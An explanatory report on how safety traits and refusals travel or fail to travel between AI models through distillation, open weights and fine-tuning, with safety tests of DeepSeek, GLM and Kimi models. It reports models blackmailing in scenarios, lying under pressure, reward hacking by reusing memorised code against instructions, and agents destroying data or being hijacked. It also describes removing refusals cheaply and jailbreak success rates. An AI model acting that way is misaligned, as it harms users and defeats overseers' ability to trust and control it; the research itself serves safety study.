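Dang and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which agents could look things up before acting and their actions took effect in a simulated system. The students destroyed something in 33.9% of attempts, and the original model did so in 6.4%. Students whose teacher had learned the same 150 tasks with reversible actions did so in 11.2%. The gap of about 23 points between the two groups of students is the best measure of how much destruction the deletion habit itself added.

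### Conditions for transfer

Researchers disagreed at first about whether subliminal learning was a general effect or specific to one training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depended on LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Transfer was strongest when the added set was medium-sized and vanished when they trained all of a model's weights. Blank and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning also needs an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. But Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, found that a steered teacher could pass on a preference without LoRA or an adaptive optimiser.

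*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the disagreement to learning rates and the amount of data. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for LoRAs (sets of added weights) of every size, though smaller ones need higher rates. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each size, the smallest LoRA transferred a preference best. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student with the smallest LoRA named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained.

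With 500,000 lists, the preference also transferred strongly to the student whose weights were all trained. Plain, non-adaptive training transferred it with 100,000 different lists but not with 10,000 lists repeated 30 times. Feng and colleagues suggest that more varied data, or fewer weights to adjust, makes individual lists harder to memorise, so training produces a simpler change that fits them all, possibly a liking for cats.

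Nief and colleagues also found that the system prompt can affect whether a student shows an inherited trait. One student was trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers with Qwen's default system prompt. When tested with the same prompt, it mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals. Without a system prompt, it did so in 13%, not far above the 9% before training. A safety test that uses a different system prompt from the one in training could therefore miss an inherited trait.

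Habits that depend on a trigger are harder to pass on. Dubiński and colleagues trained teachers to answer in French only when a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities on 90,000 number lists answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name, and never for other prompts. A student trained on the numbers alone needed 4.5 million lists and peaked at 17%. Dang and colleagues trained students on at most a few hundred plans each from a teacher that deleted things only after a trigger phrase, and the students did not pick up the habit.

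In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer without shared starting weights, which had looked like the firmest condition for it. They mainly used Pythia, a family of small open models that includes versions with different starting weights or with the pretraining text in a different order. The teacher models preferred certain animals, and the student models trained on numbers the teachers generated. The table shows how often a student gave its teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than any comparison student did, and the median gain in those runs.

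| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and text order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

These success rates are all well above chance, so transfer doesn't require shared starting weights, though they make it much stronger. This fits the gradient argument, which guarantees a pull when the weights are shared but doesn't rule one out when they aren't. The earlier failures are also consistent with this, because a few runs would easily miss a gain of one or two points. Most of the Pythia students had only 160 million weights, and the strongest transfer between different models often came after training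 so long that it harmed the student's general language ability.

Transfer between models was more dependable when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues had each student write its own text while the teacher supplied probabilities for every next word. A liking for bears passed on in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of this signal was not really hidden, because the teacher gave animal words a higher probability even when none appeared in the text. When the researchers excluded animal names from the training calculation in one test, almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

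### Copying between companies and countries

When a Chinese developer trains a model on Claude's answers, that model has different starting weights and a different architecture from Claude's, and the developer can't see Claude's output probabilities. Subliminal learning is weakest under these conditions. The letter-counting skill that passed between copies of Qwen did not pass to Nvidia's Nemotron. Nemotron counted 9.5% of letters correctly after training on the skilled Qwen's answers and 9.3% after training on an ordinary Qwen's.

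Dang and colleagues' evidence for transfer from Llama to Qwen is inconclusive. Qwen's rate of destructive first choices rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but in one of the three runs it fell to 3.6%. A Llama student's rate had risen by more than that with a harmless teacher. In a smaller test of 20 tasks, Qwen's preference for one shell command rose from 0% to 45%. Neither test included a Qwen student with a harmless teacher, so the style of the data may explain the increases.

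The Chinese companies collected far more data than any of these experiments used. In Feng and colleagues' tests, more varied data strengthened the transfer of traits between copies of the same model. Nobody has published a test of whether millions of answers would be enough to transfer traits between models with different origins.

Traits may be more likely to pass through ordinary prose than through numbers. In one case from an experiment called phantom transfer, a teacher model that favoured the United Kingdom answered everyday instructions. A filter and an AI judge removed every answer that seemed to refer to the country, yet models from other families trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. Feng and colleagues report that later researchers traced this to faint cues in the wording, which human readers and AI judges can often spot. If so, the student is imitating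 something in the text that a better filter could remove.

Several Chinese companies also used Claude to grade their student models' answers. Kim and Choi (2026) showed in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that a trait can pass through a judge's scores even when the student is never given any text the judge wrote. They detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model from the student, so Claude's grades are probably a poor route for hidden traits too.

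The stronger results apply to companies that build on the same published weights. For instance, Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, so a Chinese developer who fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 on Composer 2's answers would come close to the conditions in which subliminal learning works well.

Good traits could pass in the same way, since the gradient argument applies to any change in the teacher. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, using Llama, Qwen and OLMo models that they had first trained to give harmful responses on one kind of task. Further training with a well-behaved version of the same model as the teacher reduced harmful answers almost to their original level, whereas bad teachers had only partly spoiled good students. One likely reason for the difference is that the spoiled students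 had received extensive safety training earlier, so the good teacher was restoring old behaviour. Askin and colleagues left the good teacher's answers unfiltered, so some of the recovery may be ordinary imitation.

The same doubt applies to the student models that Dang and colleagues trained from a cautious teacher, because the filter removed destructive plans but left cautious ones in the training data. On tasks that called for deletion, these students chose a reversible action in 83% of trials, compared with 1% for the original model.

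No published experiment has shown caution passing from one company's model to another's through answers unrelated to caution. Budathoki and colleagues' results are discouraging, because their student models refused less after learning harmless tasks from larger chat models in the same family. Training a Chinese model on Claude's coding answers is therefore unlikely to make it more cautious.

Screening the data only for visible content gives a copier limited protection, especially if teacher and student share an origin. Dang and colleagues added an AI auditor to their keyword filter. The auditor removed one plan out of 1,200, and the students' average rate of destructive first choices was 41.8% afterwards, no lower than before. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had teachers with a favourite animal reword existing text and checked that the new versions were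 faithful. Students' preference for dolphins rose by 19 points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18 points when it contradicted the preference.

Restricting the subject matter of the training data helps more. Askin and colleagues trained Llama student models on answers from badly behaved copies of the same model. The students' rate of harmful responses rose from 6.7% to 57.6% after training on answers to general prompts, but only to 25.6% after training on solutions to mathematics problems.

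Filtering could even add to the problem. Dang and colleagues' keyword filter discarded between 39% and 84% of the deletion-prone teacher's plans, and they suspect that the selection of tasks that remained may itself have helped pass on the habit. They recommend testing how both teacher and student behave in ambiguous situations instead of relying on inspecting the data. The copier would need to repeat those tests after every retraining, because the students varied so much between runs of the same procedure.

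## Building on copied or published weights

A developer who downloads a model's weights gets its safety training with them, while a distiller has to recover that training from samples of the model's answers. The copy starts with all of the original's refusals and gaps in knowledge, but without the filters, monitoring and staff around the original. Any change the new owner then makes to the weights can affect how the copy behaves.

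### What stays with the original operator

DeepSeek has measured how much of its service's safety comes from outside the model. The safety appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical report on R1, describes a two-step filter. A program first checks each user message against a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation and a set of safety rules to another DeepSeek model, V3, and the service keeps or withdraws the answer based on V3's assessment.

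DeepSeek tested R1 and V3 with the filter on and off. It used 1,120 questions about discrimination, crime, harm and ethics, half in Chinese and half in English. It then combined the questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Model | Filter | Plain questions | Questions with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | On | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| R1 | Off | 25.2 | 85.9 |
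| V3 | On | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| V3 | Off | 17.6 | 36.4 |

Anyone who downloads R1 gets it without the filter. Without it, the model gives unsafe answers three times as often to plain questions and 20 times as often to jailbreaks.

The filter raised R1's refusals from 5.6% to 27.3% of the plain questions, and to 87.3% of the jailbroken ones. It did better against jailbreaks probably because they tend to contain suspicious wording that a keyword list catches. DeepSeek wrote both the filter and the test, so the filter may work less well on requests its designers didn't foresee. Still, the comparison is unusually direct because it uses the same weights with and without the filter.

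DeepSeek advises anyone who offers R1 as a service to build a similar filter. Copiers can follow this advice, but nobody can force them to. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even when a developer publishes a filter with the weights, users can trivially switch it off.

Monitoring and account bans work only when requests pass through the operator's servers. A company that sells access to a model can check who its customers are, notice one who keeps asking about explosives and close the account. It cannot see what people ask a downloaded copy.

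The operator of a closed model can also correct it or withdraw it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026. OpenAI could not have rolled back gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it is an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month, as Casper and colleagues note. Moonshot could publish a safer version of Kimi K2.5, but it cannot make anyone replace the old one.

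### How harmless training weakens refusals

Many developers train downloaded weights further, for example on a company's customer service records. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that training on even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and later researchers have mostly studied how often this happens and why.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with between 8 billion and 32 billion weights. They used five harmless datasets and short training runs, most with 1,600 examples. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

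Whether training weakened a model's refusals depended heavily on the type of data. Seven of the models went through three runs of LoRA training on each dataset. Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 of its runs. Dolly, a similar collection, did so in 18, and a set of programming instructions did so in 15. Medical exam questions never weakened refusals, and school mathematics problems did so only in OLMo 2.

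Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests. It complied with 34% to 59% after LoRA training on the three instruction datasets, and with 54% to 84% after Cao and colleagues trained all of its weights. When asked how to rob a bank, the model refused before training and after training on mathematics, but began to list the steps after training on Alpaca. This fits the explanation that seemed likely for distilled models, that training on many examples of requests followed by help overwrites the habit of refusing. Mathematics problems look much less like requests that anyone might decline, which may be why the model still refused after training on them.

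Training on mathematics can still make a model less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after training on the same mathematics problems, in the same Llama model that had kept its refusals in the other experiment. The two teams may have trained for different lengths of time or judged the answers differently. Chance also affects the results, since three runs with the same model and data could differ by as much as 26 points in Cao and colleagues' experiment.

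A model could refuse less because it no longer recognises harmful requests, or because it recognises them and answers anyway. Cao and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained a probe on each original model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Using activity at the end of the user's request, the probes still separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

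The difference appeared a few tokens later, just before the answer. There, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. Budathoki and colleagues had found that their distilled students were worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The findings may differ because the two teams looked in different places in the model.

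A probe only shows what information the model's activity contains, and the model may not use that information. But *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that turns recognised harm into a refusal. If so, the repair should take fairly little training, because the developer has to restore only the link between recognising harm and refusing. That would help explain why 100 harmful prompts were enough to strengthen refusals in the SafeSteer experiment. *RefusalGuard* also describes a modified form of fine-tuning that preserves refusals much better and still gives competitive results in mathematics. Developers who want to keep a downloaded model's refusals can therefore do so, provided they check for the loss.

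### Removing refusals on purpose

Other owners want to remove the refusals, and doing so is cheap. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues cut the refusal rate of an open model with 70 billion weights to about 1% for less than $200. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing refusals from Z.ai's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars, which is still trivial for a state or a company. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They add that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can only make this more expensive.

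A pilot test in 2026 compared how models with and without their refusals removed answered requests for help with terrorism. The testers graded nearly 2,500 answers from 23 open-weight models and four closed ones. They asked each question once, without jailbreaks or follow-up questions, and said their reason for asking was a harmful purpose, a neutral purpose or academic research. Two of the 27 models were modified copies whose refusals someone had deliberately removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

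The intact models often failed to refuse dangerous requests. About a third of all answers gave real help beyond what a web search would provide. If every model answered the same number of questions, the two stripped models supplied only about 7% of the answers, so more than a quarter of the answers from the 25 intact models must also have helped. In 15% of cases, a model warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway. Models complied 17% of the time when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when the user claimed to be a researcher.

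Open and closed models were mixed in the ranking. Claude, from Anthropic, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with MiniMax close behind. An open-weight model can therefore be good at refusing harmful requests when it is released. The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse its designers listed, and two models with their refusals removed are too few to predict what would happen to the largest models. Removing refusals can also damage a model's other abilities.

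A model's size gives some protection against misuse by individuals. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for a home computer. But a government or a hosting company could run it, and a hosting company could remove its safeguards and sell access to people without suitable hardware.

### Knowledge left out before pretraining

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how long a model stays ignorant of material left out of its pretraining text once outsiders have the weights. The team, from the research group EleutherAI and UK AISI, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, using the full text for some and a version without documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons for others.

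The filter began with a list of technical terms drawn from about 24,000 biology papers. Its strictest version discarded every pretraining document that contained at least two of the terms, roughly 8% of the total. A milder version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on a public set of biology questions that are a proxy for dangerous knowledge but are not dangerous themselves. The filtered models did no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers with each other. Their general abilities were no worse than the unfiltered model's.

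When the team tried to teach the missing subject back, the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Training on Wikipedia articles restored none of the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity on a forbidden subject. For ordinary fine-tuners, the main advantage of filtering over refusals is that training the model on something harmless will not bring the dangerous knowledge back by accident.

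The longest attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very much. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain, since the public biology questions and their accompanying papers were part of a collection that cost over $200,000 to make. That cost might stop a small group, but a government with its own biologists could afford it.

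The protection also fails if the user supplies the information. The filtered models made good use of a passage that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at this, but no combination of defences worked when the team both retrained a model and gave it the relevant text.

Filtering does not produce good behaviour either. When other researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data, their models were not consistently harder to turn towards harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from relatively few documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can show without special knowledge.

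Later experiments mostly support filtering, though they used small models and medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with model size. In the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, attackers needed up to 13 times as much text to undo filtering as to undo unlearning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the text and also trained a model to suppress medical knowledge during pretraining. Relearning that knowledge then took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

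Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) pose a serious challenge to these results in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They found that the advantage of filtering in the *Deep Ignorance* models themselves could vanish or even reverse under different attack conditions, although they tested this only with a small amount of retraining.

It is also unclear how well the method would work on frontier models. The *Deep Ignorance* models were weak for their size and had no chat training. Casper and colleagues cite a finding that one attempt at filtering for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They also leave open whether filtering can work against hacking, since attacking and defending a system require much of the same knowledge. As of 2025, the frontier developers who said they filtered their data had not explained precisely what they removed or how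 well it worked, so anyone copying their weights could not tell how much protection the filtering provided.

### Stolen weights

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. The closest recent incident is a pair of breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that a well-known criminal group carried out the first breach for money. Fireworks linked the breaches to a wave of attacks in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it.

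The intruders also reached incomplete model weights belonging to a few customers, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). Nothing suggests that the weights came from a frontier model, and an incomplete set may not work. But the second breach began at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. That provider was two steps removed from the customers whose weights were exposed, so anyone guarding valuable weights has to worry about every company that stores a copy.

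It is hard to say how much safety a stolen closed model would lose. In DeepSeek's jailbreak test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave unsafe answers to 26% of the questions and OpenAI's o1 to 12%, but DeepSeek could test these models only through their makers' services. R1's results suggest that both could do much worse without their makers' filters.

### Derivatives of Llama and Qwen

States have had little need to steal weights when good models are free to download. In June 2024, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on Meta's Llama 2 13B, according to Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report. Two of their three institutions belong to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science. The researchers fine-tuned the model to process intelligence and answer questions for operational decisions. In separate papers, researchers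 at the state aircraft maker AVIC described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics from the air, and others described using Llama in police work.

Meta's licence forbids military use and espionage. Meta called any use by the Chinese army unauthorised but had few ways to enforce its terms. RSIS (2025), a research school in Singapore, pointed out that the licence for Llama 3 contained the same ban and had the same weakness. By contrast, a military unit that wants to keep collecting answers from a closed model has to keep finding accounts that the company running the model hasn't banned.

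ChatBIT may not have been very good. Reuters could not confirm its abilities, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. They trained it on only 100,000 military dialogues, which a Meta vice-president called "a drop in the ocean". A dataset that small limits what a model can learn, but changing a model's refusals takes much less data. Cao and colleagues used 1,600 harmless examples to weaken refusals in models of similar size.

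Chinese models have since become popular starting points too. By March 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, held more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China. They were the largest family of derivatives on the site. Many are probably small experiments, and the total doesn't show how many people use them. Even so, any of them could have lost some of Qwen's refusals through ordinary training, and Alibaba has no practical way to check them all.

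Even a famous model's ancestry can be hard to trace. Luong lists DeepSeek's R1 as built on Qwen and Llama, but according to *DeepSeek-R1*, only the small distilled versions were, and R1 itself was built on DeepSeek's own V3 base model. Casper and colleagues observe that derivatives often pass through several developers in different countries, which makes it hard to tell who introduced a fault or who should answer for it. A buyer who wants to know whether a derivative still refuses dangerous requests has to test the derivative itself, because testing the original model, such as Qwen, is not enough.

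## Safety tests of Chinese open-weight models

Government institutes, rival companies and independent auditors have tested DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models for safety since 2025. The first results were very poor. Some later models refuse most openly malicious requests, but they still do hacking work when the user doesn't state a bad purpose. Until the summer of 2026 they were much worse at hacking than the leading American models, which limited what an attacker could do with them.

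### DeepSeek's models in 2025

In an early test by the networking company Cisco, DeepSeek's R1 blocked none of the harmful prompts. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the result as evidence that the model was easy to misuse. Some American models were not much safer. Cisco's attacks succeeded 86% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 64% against Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

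CAISI published a broader evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 sets of tests. Some of the tests were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies, which makes it harder for developers to train for them.

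R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but it still responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. When DeepSeek tested the original R1 with different questions and jailbreaks, and with the company's filter switched off, the model gave unsafe answers 86% of the time. DeepSeek had no motive to exaggerate that figure, so its rough agreement with CAISI's is a good reason to believe CAISI's result.

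The two tests agree less about DeepSeek's V3 line of models. In DeepSeek's test, V3 gave unsafe answers to 36% of jailbroken questions, far fewer than R1. But CAISI found V3.1, a later version, no more secure than R1-0528. Either the update made V3 easier to jailbreak, or the result depends heavily on which jailbreak the tester picks.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which malicious instructions divert an agent from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. The ratio doesn't give the absolute risk, because rates of 12% and 1% would produce it, as would 60% and 5%. Unlike jailbreaking, hijacking makes an agent act against its own user, so the finding matters even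 to a company that doesn't care whether a model refuses harmful requests.

CAISI's next two evaluations of Chinese models covered ability but not jailbreaks or hijacking. In late 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40% of a standard set of hacking problems, while GPT-5 solved 74%. In April 2026, it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of a harder set, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%.

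### GLM-5.2 and the importance of a stated purpose

GLM-5.2 did much better than the DeepSeek models of 2025 when CAISI tested its safeguards in July 2026. To test for agent hijacking, CAISI built a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and chose four harmful tasks an attacker might want done. It tried 31 publicly known attacks against each model on a practice set, then used the most effective ones in the real test. None of these hijacked GLM-5.2.

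CAISI then ran a program that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This result is weaker evidence because it covers only one harmful task, with five runs of the search.

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 hacking requests. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many hacking tasks also have legitimate uses. For each model, CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, since a model can comply with a jailbroken request and still produce nothing useful. The jailbreaks tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

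By contrast, GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks in which it worked as an agent and built an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. The tasks had no openly malicious purpose, and the model never refused even though each could run to 300 messages. With only ten tasks, a model whose true refusal rate on such work was as high as 26% would still have a 5% chance of refusing none.

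Security staff build exploits to show that a flaw is serious enough to fix, so a model's willingness to build them is not always a fault. But if a model refuses mainly because of what users say about their intentions, an attacker can avoid refusal by leaving out the purpose. Such refusals will stop careless people but do little against professionals.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored only whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, so an answer full of errors would count as a safeguard failure even if nobody could use it.

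CAISI tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with the system-level safeguards that the public versions have, including classifiers for dangerous subjects where the developer uses them. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 from downloaded weights without added safeguards. A hacker choosing between Claude and a copy of GLM-5.2 on a rented server would face the same difference, so the comparison is a fair guide to which model is easier to misuse.

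CAISI's safeguards comparison is a poor guide to how well each company trained its model to refuse. A classifier may have blocked questions that Opus 4.8 would have answered, while GLM-5.2 relied on its own refusals. The difference could be large, given that DeepSeek's filter cut the share of jailbroken questions that R1 answered unsafely from 86% to 4%. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own service, and it warns that results there might differ. A test of training alone would run both countries' models without filters. The American models in the comparison were all closed, although CAISI could easily have run an open-weight one such as gpt-oss in the same way as GLM-5.2.

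### Kimi K3 and the protection from weak ability

Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published their findings on 23 July 2026, a few days before the weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. The institutes ran the American models with system-level safeguards off to measure their full ability, so the test provides no American refusal rate to compare with K3's.

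One part of the test used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering a crash to running any code on the target, the most severe result. The other part was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for roughly 20 hours. The table's figures for the American ExploitBench average and GLM-5.2's count of severe exploits come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

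| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model achieved the most severe exploit, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven. Small differences in these scores mean little, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report that month and 24% in the joint report.

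Refusals matter only when a model is able to do the job. If a model refuses with probability r and otherwise succeeds with probability p, an attacker's chance of success on one attempt is:

(1 − r) × p

K3 attempted every task, but it almost never succeeded at the most severe exploits, so its lack of refusals gave an attacker little help. A leading American model with its filters off succeeded about half the time, so refusals and filters matter much more for that model.

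This protection is limited, because failing on all 41 flaws is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, and an attacker with a downloaded model can try as often as they like. If K3's true success rate on the simulated network were 10%, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. A real company might notice the failed attempts, but the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it was deliberately built with a way in. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it initial access.

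A skilled attacker may not need a model that can complete an exploit. K3 reached the earlier stages of some exploits, and an expert could take over from there. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee describe a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. They cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacker might have succeeded without the model, but the case is a reason not to treat a low ExploitBench score as proof that a model is harmless.

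A model that is weak at hacking can still be misused in other ways. In an August 2026 audit by the independent group Anzen Research, K3 correctly answered 89% of multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public test of biology knowledge that could help with weapons. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 87%, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 85%. Answering these questions is much easier than making a weapon, but in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) reasonably treats the spread of this knowledge, and whatever later developers do with the weights, as a bigger risk than K3's behaviour at release.

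### GLM-5.3 and the shrinking gap in hacking

UK AISI's estimate that GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven months combines results from two kinds of test. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old. On long attacks against simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was seven months old. The gap was therefore wider on the sustained work that a real attack needs.

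Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The model scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting security vulnerabilities, and Z.ai said this ability had "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training, according to the model description quoted by noze. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, also found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

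Because the two models share a base model, this improvement did not require another large pretraining run, so a shortage of chips may not preserve the gap. Models already in circulation may also improve, because anyone with GLM-5.2's weights can try training the model further, though few have Z.ai's data and staff.

In its 17 September assessment, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters report. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. On this measure, the capability gap that limited the harm from Kimi K3 in July had nearly closed by September, at least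 relative to Mythos, a model from April.

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3's safeguards and found that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues conclude that Z.ai released the model without meaningful safeguards, but add that defenders can also use its abilities.

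Z.ai describes its precautions differently. Baptista and Chen of Reuters wrote that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks while still helping with bug fixes, teaching and authorised security tests. Only the training comes with the weights, so the model may be reasonably well guarded on Z.ai's servers but easy to misuse elsewhere, and both accounts can be accurate.

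The security research firm Irregular published another test in October. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model. This is a generous standard, because the model may usually fail a scenario that it completed once. GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios. GLM-5.3 thus still seems to be well behind on long attacks, even though it nearly matched Mythos at building exploits.

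Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the testers had told it not to. The model reached correct answers while breaking the rules of the test, which is called reward hacking. This makes high scores harder to interpret, because a tester who checks only the final answer could mistake a remembered solution for skill. It is also a safety problem, because a company that gives an agent access to its systems relies on the agent to obey limits as well as finish the task.

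### Blackmail, honesty and shutdown

Most of the government tests cover misuse, where the user wants to cause harm. Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 also examined what a model does when nobody asks it to cause harm, using scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone, leak information or let a person die. The audit ran each scenario 100 times.

Agarwal ran K3 on Moonshot's own service, with reasoning on and Moonshot's filter active. Agarwal also ran the official weights on an American company's servers, with reasoning off and no filter. The table compares both setups with three other models. MASK tests whether a model stays truthful when a prompt gives it a reason to lie, and a higher score is better.

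| Measure | K3, Moonshot's service | K3, unfiltered weights | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose blackmail (%) | 4 | 22–26 | 13 | 0 | 98 |
| MASK honesty score | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Said that the scenario was a test (%) | 69–100 | 91 | 0 | 61 | 1 |

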